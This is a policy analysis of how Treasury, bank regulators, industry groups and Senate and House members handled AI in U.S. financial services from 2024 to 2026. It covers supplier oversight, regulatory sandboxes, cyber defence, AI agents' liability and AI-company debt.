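The American Bankers Association asked that any broad federal law on AI override state requirements and exclude banks from duplicate obligations. It argued that privacy law had already become a patchwork that was costly for banks and protected consumers unevenly. It also wanted regulators to update their guidance on models after public consultation. It reported that some examiners had expected community bank staff to explain an AI model's code, when the examiners should have been asking about its inputs and results.

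The association wanted nonbank lenders and technology companies to face rules like those for banks. It also wanted AI suppliers to be required to give banks reliable information, because suppliers rarely helped banks test the products they sold.

The AI laws that states might pass later were a stronger argument for preemption than those in force in 2024. Treasury noted that legislators in 31 states had introduced at least 191 AI bills in 2023, but only 14 had become law. Industry was also divided. Several insurers and their representatives told Treasury that federal regulation of AI in insurance was unwarranted because the states already regulated insurers and had adequate laws. They cited a model bulletin from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the state regulators' organisation, which reminds insurers that existing insurance law applies to decisions made with AI. By December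 2024, 18 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the bulletin.

Consumer groups worried more about weak rules than inconsistent ones. The AFR Coalition warned that insufficient oversight could amplify discriminatory patterns in credit markets. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Comment Letter to the U.S. Department of the Treasury* (2024) called for rigorous testing before firms deploy AI.

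The most detailed list of measures came from two policy groups, the Center for American Progress and Governing for Impact (2024). They wanted independent audits of AI at all financial institutions, a ban on lenders' use of credit scores from models that nobody can explain, and human review whenever a consumer disputes information in a credit report. They also wanted FSOC to designate major AI suppliers as "systemically important" if finance came to depend on them too heavily. They believed agencies could do all this under existing laws, but acknowledged that each idea needed further vetting.

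Both sides thought that regulators already had tools for overseeing AI but disagreed about how to apply them, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Issues in Financial Services Covered by Older Laws, Banks Say* (2024). They also feared depending on a few technology companies. The bankers proposed a standard-setting body and voluntary certification. The two policy groups wanted regulators to require easy switching between suppliers and a minimum number to choose from, such as five. That would be difficult if only a few companies can build the most advanced models.

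### The gap in supplier oversight

Suppose a software company sells the same AI loan-approval service to a bank and a credit union, which is a lender owned by its members. The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC can examine certain services that outside companies perform for banks, as if the bank performed them itself. The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), which supervises credit unions, can ask the credit union how it manages the supplier but cannot examine the supplier's service.

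FSOC noted in its December 2024 annual report that these powers vary among regulators. It recommended that Congress pass a law giving the relevant agencies adequate powers to examine suppliers and enforce rules against them. Treasury repeated the recommendation in its own report that month.

GAO reported in May 2025 that most of the seven federal regulators it interviewed thought their legal powers were generally sufficient to supervise AI, but the NCUA did not. Credit unions typically lack the resources to build AI themselves, so they depend heavily on outside suppliers, which the NCUA has no power to examine. GAO repeated its 2015 recommendation that Congress consider giving the NCUA this power. The NCUA's chairman was less enthusiastic and warned that examinations could reduce the quality and quantity of services offered to credit unions.

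GAO found a second weakness, which the NCUA could fix without Congress. The NCUA's guidance on model risk covered only models of interest-rate risk, and the agency had last updated it in 2016. GAO recommended broader and more detailed guidance, and the NCUA generally agreed. In March 2026 the NCUA reported that it had launched a web page of AI resources. GAO did not consider the page a substitute for that guidance and has kept the recommendation open.

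The audit also included evidence from bank supervision, which the comment letters could not provide. Since fiscal year 2020, the OCC had issued 17 AI-related "matters requiring attention", which are formal findings that a bank must correct. It also reviewed AI at seven large banks between 2019 and 2023. Many had satisfactory controls, but some had classed their AI models as low risk, which can mean less frequent checks. All seven gave the OCC only limited information on how they tested for bias. This supports the commenters who doubted that banks' existing controls were enough, at least for fair lending. GAO cautioned that its interviews with firms and other outside groups, like Treasury's, do not represent the whole industry.

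### After the change of administration

Some later events match what Treasury or the commenters had asked for, but the December report did not necessarily cause them. For example, commenters wanted common definitions and a version of the NIST framework for finance. Both appeared in February 2026, but Treasury had already planned them in March 2024.

Two documents from 2024 also confirm that the public-private work began under Biden, before the December report came out. In August, the American Bankers Association wrote that industry and government groups were already setting up projects on identity and fraud in response to Treasury's cybersecurity report. In December, Treasury mentioned that it was working with the same groups to set up a steering group on AI.

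The 2026 replacement for the model guidance only partly met the bankers' request, because it leaves out generative AI, one of the subjects they most wanted clarified.

The Trump administration held its own consultation, the AI Innovation Series. Bessent announced it at an FSOC meeting on 11 December 2025, according to U.S. Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series*. The first of its four roundtables took place on 4 March 2026, and the public launch followed on 23 March. ABA Banking Journal's *FSOC, Treasury Department launch effort to support financial sector AI adoption* (2026) described the aim as supporting AI adoption by reviewing federal regulation. The roundtables covered strategy and governance, value and efficiency, cybersecurity and risk management, and finally financial stability and economic security.

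*Treasury Concludes the Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series* (U.S. Treasury, 2026) links the series to President Trump's executive order on removing barriers to AI and to his AI Action Plan. Participants asked for clearer and more consistent regulation, much as the bankers had in 2024. Anyone could answer the 2024 RFI, whereas the roundtables brought together financial institutions, technology firms and regulators. Treasury did not mention consumer groups among the participants.

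The official view of the risk had also shifted. In 2023 FSOC listed the use of AI in finance as a vulnerability. In May 2026 Christina Skinner, the Treasury official responsible for FSOC, warned that outdated rules could threaten financial stability by making firms reluctant to innovate.

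## Hearings, letters and bills: what committee members did with Treasury's work

From March 2024 on, members of the Senate Banking Committee often took up problems Treasury had described, such as small banks' dependence on suppliers and criminals' use of AI, but mostly without mentioning Treasury's work. Elizabeth Warren and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wrote three letters about AI in early June 2026 and named none of the three documents from 2024. Rounds, Scott and Warren did not name them in their opening statements at the AI hearings of July 2025 and June 2026, and six of the witnesses did not name them in their written testimony.

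Warren was clearly willing to cite official research. Her letter of 3 June to Treasury Secretary Bessent, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published, has 33 footnotes, including one to a Federal Reserve staff paper on the suppliers that large banks share. She may have considered Treasury's 2024 documents without citing them. The most likely reason she left them out is that she and Warner were questioning Bessent about his own policies, and the documents came from his predecessor.

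Committee members also spent much of their time on subjects that Treasury's documents did not cover, especially the debts of AI companies and the sale of advanced chips to China.

### The House members who answered Treasury

The most direct reply to Treasury came from the House. On 14 August 2024, Patrick McHenry, chairman of the House Financial Services Committee (2024), and six subcommittee chairmen, all Republicans, wrote to Janet Yellen expressly in response to the RFI.

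They argued that smaller institutions often lack the money or data to build AI and so have to buy it, as Treasury's interviewees had said that spring. They wanted guidance on third-party risk to reflect this and to vary with the type of institution. They opposed a single AI law for the whole economy and preferred each regulator to oversee AI in the market it knows. They also wanted consumers to be able to stop a firm from collecting their data or have the firm delete what it holds, which was more than some of the industry's commenters had asked for.

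They also wanted regulators to set up "sandboxes", in which firms test new technology with a regulator's supervision and under relaxed rules. Treasury did not include sandboxes in its five recommendations that December. French Hill of Arkansas, one of the signatories, later became the House committee's chairman and joined a Senate effort to create sandboxes by law.

### Rounds's bill on testing AI

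Mike Rounds leads that effort. On 30 July 2025 he chaired a hearing of the committee's securities and insurance subcommittee. In his *Opening statement* (Rounds, 2025), he reintroduced the Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act, which he had first introduced in 2024. Democrats Martin Heinrich and Andy Kim and Republican Thom Tillis cosponsored the bill in the Senate.

The bill would require each financial regulator to set up a sandbox, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senators Confront Benefits of AI in Finance and Insurance Markets* (2025). For example, a bank might want to test an AI system that settles disputes over card payments, but an existing rule assumes that an employee will handle each one. The bank would ask its regulator to waive or change the rule for the test, and would have to meet requirements on transparency, consumer protection and national security. PYMNTS's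 *Senator Reintroduces Bill to Create AI Regulatory Sandbox for Financial Services*, which cites the bill by its 2024 number, reported that the regulator would have 90 days to decide and that the bank's request would be approved automatically if the regulator missed the deadline.

The automatic approval is the most questionable part. It would stop an agency from blocking a project by delaying its decision, but an understaffed agency could end up approving tests that nobody had examined. The Federal Reserve, one of the regulators covered, planned in late 2025 to cut its supervision staff by 30%.

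Rounds's evidence makes a stronger case for AI than for the bill. He cited one card network that had improved its fraud detection by up to 300% and prevented more than $50 billion of fraud in three years. The network did this under the existing rules, so the example doesn't show that those rules were in the way. He illustrated the danger of bad regulation with the SEC's proposal on predictive data analytics, which he had criticised at the September 2023 hearing. He and Warner, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, had led the opposition to it.

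But Warner was more worried than Rounds about too little regulation. He recalled a meeting where the heads of the big AI companies all raised their hands when asked whether AI needed rules, and he said the country was now going in almost the opposite direction. He thought most people would be glad if Congress had put some limits on social media in 2014. Katie Britt, a Republican, raised scams in which criminals use AI to impersonate someone, the subject closest to Treasury's March 2024 report.

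The three witnesses also covered some of Treasury's ground:

- Tal Cohen, the president of the stock exchange company Nasdaq, supported sandboxes. In *Testimony of Tal Cohen* (2025) he asked Congress to rely on existing rules where possible and to prevent a patchwork of state AI laws, much as the bankers had asked Treasury.
- David Cox of IBM complained that few developers are fully open about the data behind their language models. His remedy in *Testimony of David Cox* (2025), disclosure of training data, resembles the "nutrition labels" that banks had proposed to Treasury. IBM sells models that it advertises as transparent, so it would gain from such a requirement.
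- Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon had the closest link to Treasury. He mentioned in *Testimony of Kevin Kalinich* (2025) that he had shared some of his views at a meeting of Treasury's Federal Insurance Office in late 2024.

Rounds raised the sandbox again on 5 February 2026, when Bessent appeared before the full committee to discuss FSOC's annual report. FSOC had published the report in December 2025 and made AI one of its four priorities. A year earlier, FSOC had asked Congress for stronger powers over suppliers. In the 2025 report, according to FedScoop's *Treasury pushing for 'robust' use of AI in banking* (2026), it recommended that agencies look for "regulatory impediments" that keep financial firms from adopting AI.

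Rounds asked Bessent what the biggest impediments were. Bessent did not name any, but said there was still "a great amount of learning to do", and that regulators were therefore working with firms to introduce AI gradually, with robust use as the eventual goal. He called a time-limited sandbox a "very interesting option" that Treasury was considering, and offered to work with Rounds's staff. The main Democratic request to Bessent that winter came two weeks before the hearing, when Warren and several colleagues asked him to investigate the debts of AI companies.

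In April 2026, some participants in one of Treasury's AI roundtables proposed a different kind of sandbox, in which firms of various types would pool data and test AI tools in simulated market conditions (Treasury Department, 2026). This could help small banks that lack their own data, and it would not expose real customers to a failed test. Rounds's version would give firms relief from rules, which would not help a bank that has no model to test.

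### Warren on supervision and cyber defence

Warren's letter of 3 June 2026 is the committee's most detailed discussion of the problem described in Treasury's first report. She argued that AI models such as Claude Mythos were making attacks on banks easier while the government was weakening the people and rules that guard against them.

Her main example was a rule that the OCC and the FDIC proposed in October 2025. It would narrow what counts as an "unsafe or unsound practice", for which examiners can act against a bank. Examiners would have to show that a weakness was likely to cause material harm to the bank's finances, and possible or plausible harm would no longer be enough.

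If a bank left a flaw in its online banking system unrepaired and no criminal had yet used it, an examiner would have trouble proving that an attack was likely. Even a successful attack might expose thousands of customers' records without doing much damage to a very large bank's finances. The same proposal would revise the framework for "matters requiring attention", the findings that the OCC had used to make banks correct problems with AI.

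She added that the government had cut almost a third of the staff at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which scans banks' systems for weaknesses on request.

The argument is plausible, but Warren gave no case in which an examiner had let a weakness pass because of the changes. The agencies also said in their proposal that cybersecurity failings could still count as unsafe. Her figures on breaches do not settle the matter either, because financial firms suffered more data breaches than any other industry in both 2025 and 2024, the year before the Trump administration took office.

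Warren asked the administration to reverse its deregulation and its cuts, and to write stronger rules on four subjects: bank supervision, finding and fixing software flaws, oversight of suppliers, and sharing information about threats. She was most specific about software flaws. Banks do not have to run "bug bounty" programmes, which pay outsiders to report flaws, or give outsiders any official way to report them. She noted that a Defense Department bounty programme had found more than 2,100 flaws since 2016. She also cited security experts' warnings that standards for penetration tests, in which friendly hackers simulate an attack, were falling out of date. She asked Bessent whether Treasury had reviewed the existing rules, but did not propose wording for new ones. She gave him until 16 June to answer this and seven other questions.

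Treasury's 2024 report addressed many of these issues, but Warren wanted obligations, while the report suggested voluntary practices for banks, such as asking suppliers about the AI in their products.

### The voluntary executive order

President Trump had signed an executive order on AI and security the day before Warren wrote. It gave Bessent 30 days to consult security officials and set up the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. The clearinghouse was to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm those found, and help decide which to fix first and how to distribute the fixes. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could choose whether to take part.

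Warner criticized that choice on 3 June, at a hearing of the Senate Finance Committee, on which he also sits. He told Bessent that having "only a voluntary regime" would put the banking system at risk, and called the order a "watered-down" version of a draft he had seen. Bessent disputed this, saying the only change was that the deadline had been cut from 90 days to 30, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Bessent backs Trump's AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). He thought the order struck "a very good balance between innovation and safety". He had brought together the heads of AI companies and the largest banks, and he said banks had the strongest cybersecurity departments and other industries could learn from them.

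Bessent's defence is more convincing for large banks than for the others the order concerns. A large bank loses money when criminals break in, so it has good reason to cooperate. An AI company bears less of that loss, and a small bank may want to cooperate but lack the staff. On 8 June Warren made a similar complaint about another part of the order, a process for reviewing AI models. In a letter to Scott published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), she called the process "entirely optional" and asked him to summon Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify.

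Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents 80 companies, praised the order in his 11 June testimony to the Banking Committee, *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn* (2026). The council's members include the AI companies that a mandatory system would bind. Flynn also asked Congress for a long-term renewal of a 2015 law, then due to expire on 30 September, that protects firms from legal liability when they share information about cyber threats. Banks' fear of liability is one obstacle to the sharing that Treasury had wanted since 2024, so this request may matter more to the clearinghouse than the dispute over drafts.

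### Warner on AI agents

Warner wrote to Bessent about AI agents the day before the Finance Committee hearing. The 2024 documents contain little about agents because Treasury wrote them when banks were still trying out generative AI on internal tasks.

Sen. Mark Warner made three main requests in *Ahead of Hearing with Secretary Bessent, Warner Encourages Treasury to Better Understand* (2026), published by his office. The first was that an AI agent should owe a "duty of loyalty" to the person it acts for, as a trustee does. For example, if a customer asked her bank's agent to find the best savings account, the agent should recommend a rival bank that pays more interest, even though her own bank would lose the deposit. Warner did not explain who would be liable if the agent failed to do so. A program cannot pay damages, so the duty would have to fall on the bank, the developer or both.

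Warner's second request was for Treasury to say whether it would support supplementary guidance on how the agencies' 2023 guidance on third-party risk applies to AI. He wrote that many banks get their AI from core providers and financial technology companies, and that examiners question the banks about it without having made clear what they expect. His position was very close to Treasury's, which had recommended in December 2024 that regulators clarify their expectations. The framework that the OCC published in November 2026 partly meets the request, but only for the banks that the OCC supervises.

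Warner's third request was for Treasury to study how existing law divides liability for mistakes and fraud, and then to develop guidelines. If an agent pays the wrong person, for example, the customer should know whether the bank has to refund the money. Warner also asked Treasury to make sure that new payment methods protect customers at least as well as old ones. Ten months earlier, Kalinich had told Warner's subcommittee that the blame for an agent's mistake could lie with the developer, the company that used the agent or the person who gave it instructions. Some insurers had already stopped covering certain decisions made "solely or materially" by algorithms.

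Warner also asked what Treasury had learned from its AI Innovation Series and what it would do next. These questions were about Treasury's work under the current administration rather than its 2024 work.

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, spoke to the Banking Committee about AI agents on 11 June. In *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* (Rinehart, 2026), he warned that agents built on the same model might all react to a market signal in the same way and worsen price swings. Commenters had given Treasury much the same warning about similar models in 2024. Rinehart added that agents may act too fast for people to step in, fail in ways that tests did not anticipate, and find gaps in rules before regulators can close them. He recommended that Congress plan for several possible futures and pay for better data, but proposed no rules for banks.

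### The hearing of 11 June 2026: lending, growth and debt

Rinehart and Flynn were two of the four witnesses at the full committee's 11 June hearing, "AI and the American Dream". The others were David Feith of the Hudson Institute and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026).

Scott argued that entrepreneurs and small businesses, not government bureaucracy, would use AI to make life more affordable. He proposed judging any new regulation by whether it would hinder community banks' lending, new companies' growth or families' borrowing. He accepted that AI carried risks and wanted to reduce the major ones without slowing innovation or driving it abroad. His remarks appear in the Senate Banking Committee's *Chairman Scott Leads AI Hearing Focused on Affordability, American Innovation* (2026).

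The test is useful, but it counts only the loans that a rule might prevent, not the people whom a badly built model might wrongly refuse. Scott also said that about 20% of small businesses used AI to cut costs, and that this would mean lower prices. Rinehart's testimony gives some reason for doubt. He described a study of more than 12,000 firms in Europe and the United States, which found that AI raised productivity by 4% overall but had no statistically significant effect at the smallest firms.

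The trade association America's Credit Unions supported Scott's general position in a letter to the committee. It feared that strict rules would hurt credit unions and help the largest institutions, and asked for pilot programmes and waivers, as CUSO Magazine's *Senate Banking Committee Holds Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* reported. Some Democrats also saw benefits, including Angela Alsobrooks of Maryland, who said AI could make financial services more efficient if the country got it right (Sen. Angela Alsobrooks's office, 2026).

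Warren said little at the hearing about banks' own use of AI. Her opening statement, in the Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026), covered electricity bills, debt, jobs and, at most length, the sale of NVIDIA's chips to China. On debt, she said that AI companies borrow from private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system but themselves borrow from banks. If the AI companies could not repay, the losses could pass through the funds to the banks.

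Myers West supported her in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* (2026). She explained that technology companies often finance data centres through separate legal entities, which keeps the debt off their own balance sheets. Large technology firms issued $121 billion of new debt in 2025, and she cited a Morgan Stanley forecast of more than $500 billion for 2026. The forecast is for AI debt worldwide, so the two figures may not cover the same borrowers.

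Nobody at the hearing established how much American banks stood to lose. Warren and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that day to find out. The AI Bubble Transparency Act has three steps, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Ahead of Committee Hearing on AI and the American Dream* (2026). The Office of Financial Research, a Treasury office that gathers data for FSOC, would collect figures from banks, insurers, private credit funds and others on their investments in and loans to AI companies. FSOC would publish a report on how a collapse could spread, then recommend remedies to regulators and Congress. Warren turned to legislation after Treasury did not confirm it would carry out the inquiry she had requested in January.

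The bill would not give regulators information about the AI that banks use, so it deals with a different danger from the one in Treasury's 2024 documents. A bank could have large loans to data centres, or none, however much AI it uses itself.

An older bill, the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, was closer to Treasury's reports. Warner and John Kennedy introduced it in December 2023, three months before the first report, so it could not have drawn on Treasury's work. It would have had FSOC coordinate regulators' response to AI threats such as deepfakes and look for gaps in their rules. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Rounds's bill had not become law when he questioned Bessent in February 2026.

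### The proposals beside Treasury's

| Subject | Treasury, 2024 | Warren and Warner | Rounds and Scott |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Congress should give agencies adequate powers to examine them | Warren: stronger rules on oversight. Warner: guidance for banks on judging AI suppliers | No specific proposal in their opening statements |
| Supervisory guidance | Regulators should clarify what they expect | Warren: reverse the loosening of supervision. Warner: explain how third-party guidance applies to AI | Rounds: let regulators waive or change rules for tests |
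| Information sharing | Industry and government should share more about AI, and Treasury more of its fraud data | Warren: stronger rules on sharing threat information. Warner: more than voluntary cooperation | Rounds: let regulators and firms learn from tests together |
| Consumer protection | Look for gaps in the rules, and have firms check AI against existing law | Warner: a duty of loyalty and clear liability for errors | Rounds: safeguards as a condition of testing. Scott: ask whether a rule would restrict credit |

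Warner's position on guidance was the closest to Treasury's, while Warren went well beyond Treasury on enforcement. Rounds wanted regulators to ease the rules for AI tests, whereas Treasury had mainly wanted them to explain the rules.

Treasury's most concrete request, which required an act of Congress, was to let regulators such as the NCUA examine the companies that supply credit unions with AI. It got the least attention, and regulators still lacked this power. Warren and Warner both asked the executive branch to act on suppliers, but neither asked for the power in the June letters, and neither Rounds's bill nor the AI Bubble Transparency Act would grant it.
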